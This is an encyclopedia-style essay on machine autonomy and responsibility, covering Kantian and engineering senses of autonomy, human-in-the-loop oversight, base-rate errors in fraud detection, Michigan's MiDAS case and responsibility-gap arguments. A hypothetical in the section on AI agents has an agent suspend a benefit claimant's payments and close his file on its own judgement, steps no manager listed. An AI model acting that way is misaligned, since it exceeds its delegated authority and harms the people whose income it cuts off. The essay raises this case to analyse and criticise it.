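# The autonomy of AI systems as an ethical concern: machines that act without human input and replace human judgement

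## What autonomy means when it is said of a machine

The autonomy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is its capacity to carry out a task without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars have some autonomy, as do weapons that select their own targets, programs that trade shares, and AI agents. An AI agent, today usually built around a language model, pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. The ethical debate about autonomous systems has grown as they have come to do more, because much of what they do used to require human judgement. A customer could ask a bank clerk about a refused loan, but when a program refuses one, people disagree about who should answer for the refusal, whether banks should leave such refusals to programs at all, and how much difference it makes to have an employee watching.

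A good part of the disagreement starts with the word "autonomy". In Greek, *autonomia* was the condition of a city that lived under its own laws. Philosophers extended the idea to persons, and engineers later applied it to machines in a much weaker sense. An "autonomous" vacuum cleaner, for example, is one that moves without being pushed. Both uses are legitimate, but it is a mistake to go from the fact that a machine runs by itself to a conclusion that holds only for beings who govern themselves, such as that the machine is to blame.

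### Moral autonomy and operational autonomy

Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), called a will autonomous when it is a law to itself. A shopkeeper who gives honest change only because cheats lose customers is following a rule that depends on his interest, and he would have no reason to follow it if all his customers were passing strangers. Another shopkeeper, who gives honest change because he could not will that everybody cheat, acts autonomously, since the rule comes from his own reason and holds for strangers too.

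For Kant, the self-given law has to be one that any rational being could will. Later accounts of self-government are less demanding. On a view that Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin made familiar in the 1970s, people govern themselves when, on reflection, they endorse the desires that move them. A smoker who wishes she did not want the next cigarette does not meet this condition, however admirable her principles. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, describes a fully autonomous agent as one that plans its life by a set of values, beliefs and higher-order desires, which it revises with experience. These accounts all concern moral autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by reasons or principles one accepts as one's own.

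Moral autonomy does not depend on who directs someone's actions. A prisoner keeps hers even when guards direct every hour of her day. A robot vacuum cleaner working alone in an empty flat has no moral autonomy, but it does have operational autonomy, the capacity to carry out a given task, under given conditions, without human direction of each step.

A system has operational autonomy from a particular person, for a particular task, under particular conditions. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous from its owner, for cleaning floors, in a flat without stairs. It is not autonomous from its manufacturer, which can change its software overnight, or for the task of emptying its own dust bin. Describing a system as autonomous is therefore not very informative unless the person, task and conditions are specified.

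Wheeler ties autonomy in machines to control, which comes in degrees and does not require mastery of every force at work. A good footballer cannot control the wind but may still use it to curl a free kick into the net. Similarly, someone can steer a self-controlling thing by arranging what it will respond to, and it stays self-controlling. So a system may be autonomous from the employee who operates it while somebody else, who sets its limits and inputs, keeps a good deal of control over what it does.

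Scholars disagree about how firmly to separate the two kinds of autonomy. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* discusses Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who grant machines autonomy in the engineering sense but reserve "true" autonomy for human beings, because they think only human beings choose freely how to act. Tollon objects that this makes a question about machines depend on whether human beings have free will, which philosophers show no sign of settling. The objection applies to Johnson, who bases human responsibility on choices that nothing determines in advance. It has much less force against the view that self-government means acting on desires one endorses, since a person could do that in a deterministic world. One can therefore keep the distinction without taking a side on free will.

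Tollon also gives a case that shows why the distinction matters. A person programs a strike location into a military drone. The drone acts without further human input from take-off, and the people at the location turn out to be civilians. The drone has operational autonomy for the whole flight, but nobody would hold it morally responsible, because a person made the error before take-off. Tollon admits that the case is oversimplified, but it still shows that a machine can act autonomously without being responsible.

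### Why running unaided is not enough

Machine autonomy is most often defined as acting without human intervention. This definition is too broad because it also covers machines that engineers usually call automatic, meaning that a person has decided beforehand what the machine will do in each circumstance it can register. Thermostats and music boxes work this way, and so do typical industrial robots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, these robots follow completely defined scripts, with minimal sensory input and no learning.

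Writers on the subject have therefore added further conditions. One is learning, which means that the system's past experience shapes what it does, so two copies from the same factory may come to behave differently. Another is adaptability, which lets a system cope with surroundings its makers did not describe. A third is that the system chooses how to reach the goal it is given. In reinforcement learning, for example, a programmer specifies what earns a reward, and the program finds by trial and error a sequence of actions that earns it, which the programmer may not have foreseen.

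A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A satellite navigation program picks a route that no person wrote down but may never learn anything, while a spam filter learns every day but has only two things it can do with a message. It therefore seems better to treat the conditions as dimensions than as a checklist. Wheeler adopts such a scheme from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who asks how far an entity's history has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms are self-generated, and how far the entity can reflect on them and change them. Boden uses "self-generated" to mean order that emerges from local rules with no overall plan. In a well-known computer simulation, virtual birds formed flocks and steered round obstacles although each bird followed just three rules: it kept clear of its neighbours, did not stray far from them, and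 matched their speed. An entity with high values on all three of Boden's dimensions is far out in what Wheeler calls "autonomy space". Wheeler argues that even this entity would lack the ability to arrive at its own life-plan and amend it in the light of evidence, which is part of full self-government.

A more radical complaint, which Tollon takes from Richard Alterman, is that the engineering sense of "autonomous" applies to nothing at all. Alterman observed that developers repeatedly prepare a system, run it, hit an error and prepare it again, so whatever intelligence the system shows is a joint product of people and machine. Tollon concludes that "independent of human control" fails to describe AI systems at the level of their design. The observation is sound, and if anything it fits current AI systems better than older ones, given how often companies revise them after release. But it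 shows only that a system is not autonomous from its developers over its whole life. The drone was still autonomous from its operator between take-off and strike, which is the kind of statement the relational definition was for.

### The criteria of Floridi and Sanders

Twenty-two years ago Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, offered a stricter test for when a system counts as an agent, and much of the later literature is a quarrel with it. They describe a system by its states and by its transition rules, the rules that take it from one state to the next. It is an agent if it meets these criteria:

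- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing state;
- autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the transition rules themselves.

"Autonomy" in this list requires very little. A clock in a sealed box has it, because the clock changes state without a stimulus. Adaptability matters most, and whether a system has it depends on what one can observe. Floridi and Sanders call the chosen set of observable features a *level of abstraction*, which is the other half of their proposal. A car's owner, mechanic and insurer describe it by different features, and each description may be correct.

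Whether a machine counts as an agent can depend on the level at which it is observed, as Donald Michie's Menace shows. Built in 1961 from matchboxes and beads, Menace learned to play noughts and crosses. It had a box for each of some 300 positions, with coloured beads inside standing for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose each move, removed beads after a loss, and added beads after a draw or a win, until losing moves had almost disappeared. Somebody who watches one game sees a machine that responds and makes moves but does not learn. Somebody who watches a tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is adaptive and counts as an agent. Somebody who can look inside the boxes sees that the stock of beads changes but the rule for drawing, adding and removing them does not. Because this transition rule stays fixed, Menace does not count as an agent at that level.

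The same ambiguity applies to current language models. Developers commonly fix a model's parameters before release, so in one sense its rule does not change. But its behaviour changes with everything it has read during a task, and a user who cannot see its internal workings will call that adapting.

There is a little evidence that ordinary observers also respond to the level of description. *Limits of Autonomy* (Bryson, 2026) reports a pilot study with humanoid robots in which making the robot's workings visible improved people's understanding of it, lowered the autonomy they perceived in it, and raised their sense of human control. If the result holds, some of what people call a machine's autonomy reflects observers' ignorance of how it works, and an account of responsibility should not rest on that part.

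Floridi and Sanders extended their account of agents to moral agents. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if some action violates it. This definition doesn't require a mind, and they speak of "mind-less morality". They argue from a case in which a camera over a hospital bed shows two attendants who take readings, adjust treatment and revise their methods as results come in. One kills the patient and the other cures her. Both actions matter morally, but a viewer can't tell from the recording which attendant is human and which is a machine. If the human counts as a moral agent on this evidence, they argue, so does the machine. In an early version from 2001, which Stahl quotes, they explicitly call for widening the class of moral agents to include artificial ones.

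The obvious objection is that this counts systems that understand nothing as moral agents. A spam filter interacts, changes state and adapts to its user's corrections. If it bins a letter with a patient's test results, it has done harm, and by the criteria it is a moral agent that acted badly, though it has no notion of a patient, a letter or harm. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises the use of all three criteria on these grounds, and finds that a moral agent has become, in essence, any system viewed at one particular level. The choice of level also looks biased, because the camera leaves out whether anybody understood what they were doing, which many philosophers would say is what separates the two attendants. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, instead used the same levels to show differences between human moral agents and computers.

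Floridi and Sanders accept a larger class of moral agents as the "cost" of their approach, which in return lets them discuss the conduct of animals and organisations without first settling what goes on in anyone's mind. They also say that a moral agent in their sense need not be responsible for anything. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to use the term "moral agent". *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* gives the ordinary usage, in which a moral agent is an agent that is also accountable for its behaviour. That usage is better for questions about blame, since it limits the term to beings that can act rightly or wrongly and can fairly be held responsible for doing so. Floridi and Sanders still identified something real, but it should have a plainer name, such as "a source of moral harm or benefit".

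Agency without moral agency is common. A traffic light and a police officer at a crossroads perform the same function, but only the officer can wave an ambulance through because she sees why it matters, and only she can be at fault for failing to. According to Tollon, Johnson and Noorman describe machines that "act for" people in much this way, as when an online trading platform does what a stockbroker once did for a client, within limits that the client and the designers set. They compare such machines with human representatives only in function. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that "agent" is a technical term in software engineering for software that acts on its own, while philosophers tie agency to intentions and mental states. "AI agent" is used in the engineering sense, so the term does not imply that a system has intentions or mental states.

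### Running alone and deciding alone

*Technical autonomy* concerns how much a system can do unaided, and *decisional autonomy* concerns whether its output takes effect without a person's decision. A system can have much of one and little of the other. A program that goes through a hospital's X-rays overnight, measures what it finds and produces a ranked list has a high degree of technical autonomy. It has almost no decisional autonomy if a radiologist then reads the list and determines who gets treatment. A crude formula that rejects every loan application below a certain score has very little technical autonomy, but it has a high degree of decisional autonomy if no one reviews the rejections.

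Gounaris and Kosteletos (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Algorithm of Good*, base their discussion of moral and legal judgement on this difference. They treat advisory systems as a less severe moral problem than what they call regulatory systems, to which people have handed the final decision. They also warn that an advisory system may tacitly become regulatory when the people it advises assume that AI is objective and effective and stop treating its advice as something they might reject. This can happen without any change to the software or to job descriptions. Decisional autonomy is therefore harder to establish than technical autonomy, because a laboratory test can measure what a program does unaided, but finding out who decides requires observing how people use the program at work.

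A machine may also make decisions while appearing only to carry out instructions. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that, in adding a feature to a piece of software, also decides how long the feature keeps user data, whether personal details end up in the logs, and whether the new page works with a blind user's screen reader. A developer approves the change as a whole, and perhaps no person ever deliberately made any of those choices.

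### Paying invoices with a person in, on and out of the loop

A person's role in a system's operation is usually described in terms of a "loop". A person is *in the loop* if she must approve each action, *on the loop* if she can watch the system and stop it, and *out of the loop* if she does neither. In *Ethical perspectives on AI Agents and Agentic AI*, Hahn, Tretter and Dabrock (2026) consider the question of which role a person should have more pressing for AI agents than for earlier systems, because agents are technically more autonomous and have more connections to other systems.

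Suppose a company receives 300 invoices a day and buys software to pay them. The software compares each invoice with the order and with the warehouse's record of what arrived, then prepares a bank transfer. One day the company receives a forged message with new bank details, apparently from a regular supplier, followed by an invoice for €40,000. The goods are real and the amount is right, but the new account belongs to a thief.

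With Ana in the loop, no money leaves until she approves the transfer. The software has done all the reading and matching, so it is technically autonomous, but in decisional terms it only advises. She can refuse or call the supplier first, but she may do neither if she has one hour for the day's 300 invoices, which leaves twelve seconds for each.

If she is on the loop rather than in it, the transfers appear on her screen during the day and go out at four o'clock unless she stops them. The thief no longer needs her approval, and his transfer will go through if she is at lunch or busy with another line of the list. She also has to act before four, because halting the software afterwards will not bring back the €40,000.

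If Ana is taken out of the loop, the software pays each invoice as it matches, and she hears of the fraud a month later, when the real supplier writes to ask for his money. People no longer check each payment, but they still oversee the system more broadly and at longer intervals. A finance director chose the arrangement, somebody set a ceiling on single payments, and an auditor will read the accounts at the end of the year.

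The software is the same program in all three versions, so a person's place in the loop depends on how an organisation uses the system and cannot be determined from a product description. It can also vary within one organisation. The company could let payments under €500 go out unseen, put Ana on the loop for payments up to €10,000, and require her approval above that. Some scales for AI agents have more grades than these. A person's place in the loop also depends on which action is being considered. If the software treats any mismatch of up to two per cent as a match, Ana may approve every transfer without having had any part in setting that tolerance, which affects all of them.

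### Control, knowledge and the senses of "responsible"

The thief is to blame for the €40,000. Whether anybody at the company shares the blame depends on two conditions that philosophers usually trace to Aristotle, who in the *Nicomachean Ethics* excused people for what they did under force or through ignorance. The person must be someone who could have influenced the outcome (the *control condition*) and could have known what was at stake (the *knowledge condition*). A person who could have known but didn't can still be blamed. For example, people blame a driver for not knowing that his brakes were worn if checking them was easy and up to him.

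When Ana is in the loop, she meets the control condition on paper, but with twelve seconds per invoice she probably had little chance to know the bank details were forged. When she is on the loop, she had some control until four o'clock and perhaps a warning on her screen. How far she is to blame then depends largely on how the warning looked and how many false ones came before it. When she is out of the loop, she meets neither condition, and it would be unfair to blame her. The finance director, however, chose the arrangement and could easily have learned that forged bank details are a common fraud. So blame can move up the organisation as the person at the screen loses control, though there may be no one higher up who meets both conditions.

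Responsibility can also mean things other than blame. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in the 1960s with a story about a sea captain, in which he used the same word for the captain's duties, his drunkenness, the loss of the ship and the verdict of the court. The invoice case involves at least five senses worth distinguishing.

*Causal responsibility* belongs to whatever brought the loss about. Both the forged message and the software have it, just as a storm may be responsible for a power cut. *Blame* requires control and knowledge, so it falls only on people, or on whatever else turns out to be a moral agent. *Legal liability* falls on whoever the law will punish or make pay, whether or not they were at fault. The company will normally still owe the supplier his €40,000, whoever was careless. *Duty of role* concerns what someone is supposed to do. If it is Ana's job to telephone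 suppliers who change their bank details, she had that responsibility on Monday, before anything had gone wrong.

*Answerability* is the obligation to explain what happened and to give reasons that others can question. The finance director may owe the board an answer even if he did nothing blameworthy. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that to explain its own reasoning, an AI system would need far more serious moral autonomy than people then ascribed to such systems. That may still be true, even though language models can now produce a fluent explanation of anything on request. The explanation can be accurate and useful to an investigator, but nobody stands by its reasons or is bound by them next time. Cheong and colleagues similarly point out that the sentence "the agent decided" in an incident report names no accountable person.

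Grodzinsky and colleagues asked computer scientists whether an artificial agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does. The answer depends on the sense of "responsible". The designer remains one of the causes of the agent's actions however much the program has changed. Legislatures and courts decide who is liable, and they can hold the designer liable regardless of how the program developed. Blame depends on whether the designer, when releasing the program, could still have influenced it and could have known what it was likely to become.

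## What changes when a system acts on patterns it has learned

The software that paid invoices in the earlier example followed a rule that any employee could have read out: pay if the invoice matches the order and the delivery. Many current systems contain no such rule. Instead, developers give a program thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts its settings until it sorts those cases well. It then classifies new cases by the patterns it has found. This pattern detection causes some problems even when a person makes every decision, and automatic action also causes problems when a person wrote every rule. A system that combines the two can cut off someone's income even though nobody chose the rule it used or decided to apply it to that person.

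### Three ways to run a benefits office

Suppose an unemployment benefit office wants to find people who claim while secretly working. A manager could write a rule to suspend any claim if an employer reports wages for a week in which the claimant reported none, and have software apply it overnight. No official looks at Mr Novak's file before his money stops, but the manager chose in advance what would happen to people in his position. Mr Novak can challenge the rule, perhaps because employers often report holiday pay late, and the manager can defend or change it.

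The office could instead train a detector on ten years of claims that investigators had marked as honest or fraudulent. The detector gives each new claim a score between 0 and 1, and an official reads the files with high scores. Nobody wrote the scoring rule, but an official still decides whether to stop Mr Novak's payments, and he can ask her why.

Suppose the office connects this detector to the payment system, so that any score above 0.8 suspends the claim. No manager decided that people like Mr Novak should lose their benefit, because no manager knows what in his claim produced the score. No official decided his case either. People did pick the old claims, take the investigators' marks as the truth, set the cut-off and switch the system on. These choices matter for blame, but they were about claims in general. In making them, nobody judged what counts as a good reason to stop a person's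 benefit, or whether there was such a reason in Mr Novak's case.

Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020) argue in *Moral control and ownership in AI systems* that designers can leave moral control with humans, diminish it, or prevent it. The benefits office comes close to preventing it by changing one setting.

### What a flag is worth

Let 100,000 people claim benefit, of whom 1%, or 1,000, are committing fraud. The detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 guilty claimants and, since 5% of 99,000 is 4,950, a much larger number of innocent ones. Only 900 of its 5,850 flags are right, which is about 15%. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure:

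P(fraud, given a flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The detector classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. Most of its flags are still wrong because honest claimants outnumber dishonest ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among honest claimants produces more flags than a high detection rate among dishonest ones. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, two-thirds of the flags would be right. With fraud at 1%, the office would have to cut false alarms from 5% to about 0.9% of honest claims for half its flags to be right.

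How much harm the wrong flags do depends on what a flag sets off. If flags go to a reviewer and payments continue in the meantime, the 4,950 innocent claimants lose very little and may never hear of it. The office gains a good deal, because its officials read 5,850 files instead of 100,000, and roughly one file in six or seven is fraudulent rather than one in a hundred. At twenty minutes a file this takes 1,950 hours, somewhat more than one official's working year. If reviewers recognised every fraud and cleared nine in ten of the innocent, the office would stop 1,395 claims, and 65% of those stops would be right. (That may be generous, since how well reviewers do is an empirical question.)

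If flags stop payments directly, 4,950 innocent people lose their income at once. The evidence against them is the same as before, but the office now treats it as a verdict. To correct the mistake, they must notice that the money has stopped, work out what the office believes about them, and object in time. Anyone who fails to do so stays in the records as a fraudster. If the office trains its next detector on those records, the new detector will repeat the old one's mistakes.

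Acting on a weak flag can still be reasonable when mistakes are easy to fix. A bank that blocks a card payment and texts the customer will often be wrong, but the customer can put it right in a minute. The benefits office stops payments to 5.5 innocent people for every fraud it stops. If one is willing to add up harms, automatic suspension makes sense only where stopping one fraud does at least 5.5 times as much good as suspending one innocent person does harm. That seems very unlikely when people live on the money.

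### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find benefit fraud, set penalties and collect the money. According to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency wanted software that would decide as many parts of the claims process as possible.

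The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), a case brought by five claimants. MiDAS compared employers' wage reports with claimants' eligibility, and when it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had ten days to reply online or fourteen on paper. If she didn't, MiDAS recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefit and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she did not appeal within 30 days and still did not pay, MiDAS had her tax refunds intercepted, and the agency then took money from her wages.

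Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS was not programmed to determine whether a claimant intended to mislead anyone. It could not distinguish claimants who had missed a letter from those who did not reply because they were guilty. For example, after Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer it, and the agency demanded $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties.

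Some of the wage figures were also wrong. Judge Lawson (2018), in *Cahoo v. Sas Inst. Inc*, recounts the claimants' allegation that MiDAS averaged a person's income over a quarter and assigned the average to every week. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other seven, would appear to have earned $500 in each of the thirteen weeks. The 2020 opinion cites some evidence that this happened. The agency had found that one claimant, Khadija Cole, earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

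The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the fraud findings in the 40,195 cases the computer had resolved, and 44% in the 22,589 it had started and then passed to an investigator. These results are better evidence than the 93% error rate that press reports often gave, following Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That figure came from a partial review, which covered 22,427 cases according to a *Guardian* report in the AI Incident Database.

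The figures don't show that human involvement halved the errors, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random and the cases they received may have been stronger to begin with. Staff also worked from the same decision rules as the computer. In the file of another claimant, Michelle Davison, employees' names appear beside every step but one in the relevant period, yet she still received a fraud finding because she had not returned a questionnaire sent to an old address. She later won her appeal. A 44% reversal rate is also very high for fraud findings that a person had handled.

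By coincidence, 85% of the flags in the invented example are also wrong, but those flags fall on people who have done nothing. In most of the Michigan reversals, the claimant had received money she was not entitled to, and the mistake was calling it fraud. MiDAS often detected real discrepancies in the records but misclassified them.

MiDAS also followed written rules rather than learned ones. The agency supplied what it called logic trees, branching lists of if-then rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded them. The court remarked that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Route Fifty's *Michigan turns to analytics to stop fraud, waste and abuse* (2013) reported that Michigan bought analytics software from SAS for a separate fraud detection system, but the court's account of the findings rests on the logic trees. The failure of MiDAS is therefore strong evidence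 that connecting a poor test to an automatic penalty is dangerous, but not evidence about machine learning. If anything, it suggests that people who worry about learned systems should worry at least as much about the actions those systems can trigger.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against using the decision trees for fraud and that his advice was not followed. He could object because he could read the trees, which would have been harder with a learned detector.

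### Weak evidence, opacity and untraceable causes

In 2016, Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues published a map that distinguishes between the many complaints people have about automated decisions. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* reproduces it in adapted form. In the map, an algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, then triggers an action based on that evidence. The evidence may be inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided. The action may be unfair, or may gradually change how people see and organise the world. Any of these problems can make it hard to find the cause of a harm and the person responsible, a difficulty Mittelstadt and colleagues call traceability.

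The 15% flags rest on *inconclusive* evidence. A correlation can be real and still be weak evidence about Mr Novak, because it describes a population and the office acts against an individual. Evidence is *misguided* when the data are poor, as when wages are averaged over weeks in which the person did not earn them. More data or a second source can help with both problems.

Opacity, which the map files under *inscrutable* evidence, means that people cannot follow how the system got from the data to the conclusion. Sometimes this is only because a company keeps its data or code secret, but learned systems are often too complex to follow even when nothing is hidden. A detector may use 400 features of a claim, and the effect of each may depend on many others, so a late-night application might raise one claimant's score and lower another's. The office could publish every number in the program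 without giving Mr Novak a reason he could dispute. The program may also change whenever the office retrains it. The Council of Europe is right to warn against treating transparency as a cure for everything, because an explanation doesn't improve the evidence. If Mr Novak learns that his score rose because he once shared an address with a fraudster, he can object to that, but the office still has no better evidence of whether he is honest.

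*Traceability* is a separate problem, since a harm can be hard to trace even when every rule is legible. In Michigan, the system marked automatic steps with the word "batch". In the case of the claimant Kristen Mendyk, "batch" appeared beside changes made within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., yet the agency's designated witness concluded that an examiner had made the findings. The discrepancy came to light only through a lawsuit. Gonzalez Fabre and his co-authors point out that AI systems are often networks of machines that pass information and decisions to each other. They think people can keep such a network within moral control only if they can trace the inputs and outputs at each point.

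### When the pattern chooses the next step

The benefits detector can only flag a claim or leave it alone. An AI agent uses learned patterns to choose one action after another from many options. Its language model receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and produces text. If the text contains a request to use a tool, other software carries out the request and adds the result to the record. The model then uses the updated record to produce the next step.

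Suppose the office tells an agent to resolve suspicious claims. The agent might look up Mr Novak's former employer, send him a letter, treat a week without a reply as an answer, suspend his payments and close the file. No manager listed those steps. With the detector, a person at least set the cut-off at 0.8, but the agent itself decides in each case how much evidence is enough and what to do about it.

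An agent's earlier actions also shape the evidence for its later ones. If it writes to the wrong address, the lack of a reply will look suspicious. Even a small error rate adds up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from a mistake, it will complete a twenty-step task correctly only about 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). The office can evaluate a detector by counting its wrong flags, but to evaluate an agent it has to judge whole sequences of actions, many of which will occur only once.

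The office keeps some control, though. It can let the agent draft letters but not send them, or deny it access to payments. It can also give the agent instructions in ordinary language, such as never to suspend a claim before the claimant has replied, which it could not do with the detector. If the model follows such an instruction reliably, a written rule again governs part of what the system does.

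### Who does what is left

In an office without computers, the same few people may write the rule, decide the case, review the result and answer for it. Automation reassigns these tasks, and sometimes no one is left responsible for one of them.

People write the rule for a learned system by choosing examples, labels and a cut-off. The investigators who marked claims as fraudulent years ago helped write that rule without knowing it.

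An automated system can end up deciding cases in an overnight run. Michigan's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had instead proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner make them. But an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would still have been easier. CSG also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, which seems more reasonable in hindsight than it did to CSG.

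In Michigan, reviewing the result fell largely to the accused. Grant Bauserman protested on time when the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway, three months before it cleared him (*Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, recounts that the agency's bankruptcy unit had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid. The head of collections had no power to stop a collection, and her staff told callers who disputed a finding to hang up and call customer service.

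*Answering for it* came last. In September 2015 an official at the US Department of Labor told the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. She replied that the regulations contained no such limit, but she had already switched the feature off. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified. The state supreme court held in 2022 that claimants could sue the state for damages, and Bridge Michigan reports that the state settled a class action for $20 million that autumn. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), however, Chief Judge Sutton ruled for Moffet-Massey and Geskey because the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures they faced violated clearly established law. That ruling leaves open whether either official was to blame. Investigators could examine that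 question because the rules were written down and Moffet-Massey's name was on the forms under the words "authorized by". If the agency had used a learned detector, investigators would have had no such rules to show anyone, and some philosophers think that in such cases there may be no one to blame.

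## The view that autonomous machines leave no one responsible

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and it seems that someone should be blamed or answer for it, but no person can fairly be held responsible. Those who believe in such gaps argue that a machine-learning system can cause harm that nobody foresaw or was in a position to stop. They don't think the machine is to blame instead.

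### Matthias on machines that learn

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has three premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine do not fix its behaviour. It changes its own rules as it works, in response to surroundings that nobody can fully predict.
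3. Some harms result from behaviour that the machine acquired in this way.

He concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those harms.

Matthias thinks an ordinary machine's operating manual determines whether its maker or its user is responsible. The manual lists what the machine will do, so a user who follows it has control and is responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. Candles come without a manual, but everyone knows how they behave, so someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. The manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that changes its own rules cannot have a manual that lists what it will do.

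Matthias first describes a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers by radio, with a delay of 20 minutes. The technician loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing.

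In another example, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its developers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, but false alarms can still seriously harm patients. He also imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a child.

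The examples differ in how well they support the conclusion. The cancer program's false alarms are expected, since its developers chose to allow more of them. If nobody is to blame for them, it is because that choice was reasonable, not because anyone lost control. The robot dog is a better example because it learned to gallop after it was sold. But even without predicting the galloping, the manufacturer could have foreseen that a robot moving around a flat might hit a child.

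Matthias also describes a gradual loss of control across several generations of software. A programmer can inspect every line of a conventional program, but someone who trains a neural network can only test it and infer what it has learned. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. Mistakes are then unavoidable, because the machine learns by trial and error. A human supervisor may not help, since the machine may have better information or act too fast.

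Language models with fixed parameters do not fit the second premise exactly, but a weaker version holds because nobody can tell from the parameters what a model will do. Matthias doesn't recommend banning learning machines. He thinks society is unwilling to do without them, and that morality and law therefore have to deal with the gap.

### Does unpredictable mean uncontrolled?

The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody can predict the machine's behaviour in detail" to "nobody has control over it". Someone who drops bricks from a roof into a busy street cannot predict whom he will hit, but he controls whether he drops them. Similarly, a manufacturer may know that a machine will fail about once in a thousand uses without knowing when. It can still limit what the machine can do or decide not to sell it.

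Matthias answers in a footnote that a statistical fact does not guarantee against errors and so does not help with responsibility. This does not follow, because people often blame each other for taking risks. A drunk driver will probably get home without hitting anyone, but he is to blame if he does hit someone.

A better defence distinguishes blame for taking a risk from blame for the harm that follows. Suppose that careless surgeons kill 2 in every 1,000 patients, and a surgical robot would kill 1 in 1,000 through strange movements that nobody can explain. A hospital that switches to the robot does nothing wrong. Before the switch, a surgeon was to blame for each of the two deaths. Afterwards there is one death and no one is to blame for it, even though the hospital knew the failure rate. Some people would welcome this change. Defenders can therefore accept that people control the risk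 and still claim that no one is to blame for the harm.

It is also only possible to weigh a risk if one has thought of it. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a robot that helps care home residents out of their chairs and adapts to their preferences. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Its developers had worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make it safe. Porter finds that people do lack control and knowledge in some cases of unforeseen harm, though not in all. (She denies that this creates a gap, because she traces responsibility to those who delegated the task to the machine.)

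Whether Tom's injury was foreseeable depends on how we describe it. Anyone could have predicted that a lifting robot might pull too hard, even though nobody could have predicted the effect of an unusual preference and a lawnmower. The broader description seems more relevant to blame when an easy precaution, such as limiting the robot's force, would have prevented every injury that fits that description. So Matthias's argument applies to fewer harms than he suggests. It applies when nobody could reasonably have anticipated that kind of harm, and perhaps also when people anticipated the risk and were right to take it.

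### Sparrow on weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues by elimination that it would be wrong to use sufficiently autonomous weapons in war. He starts from the principle that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when no one answers for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find a responsible person.

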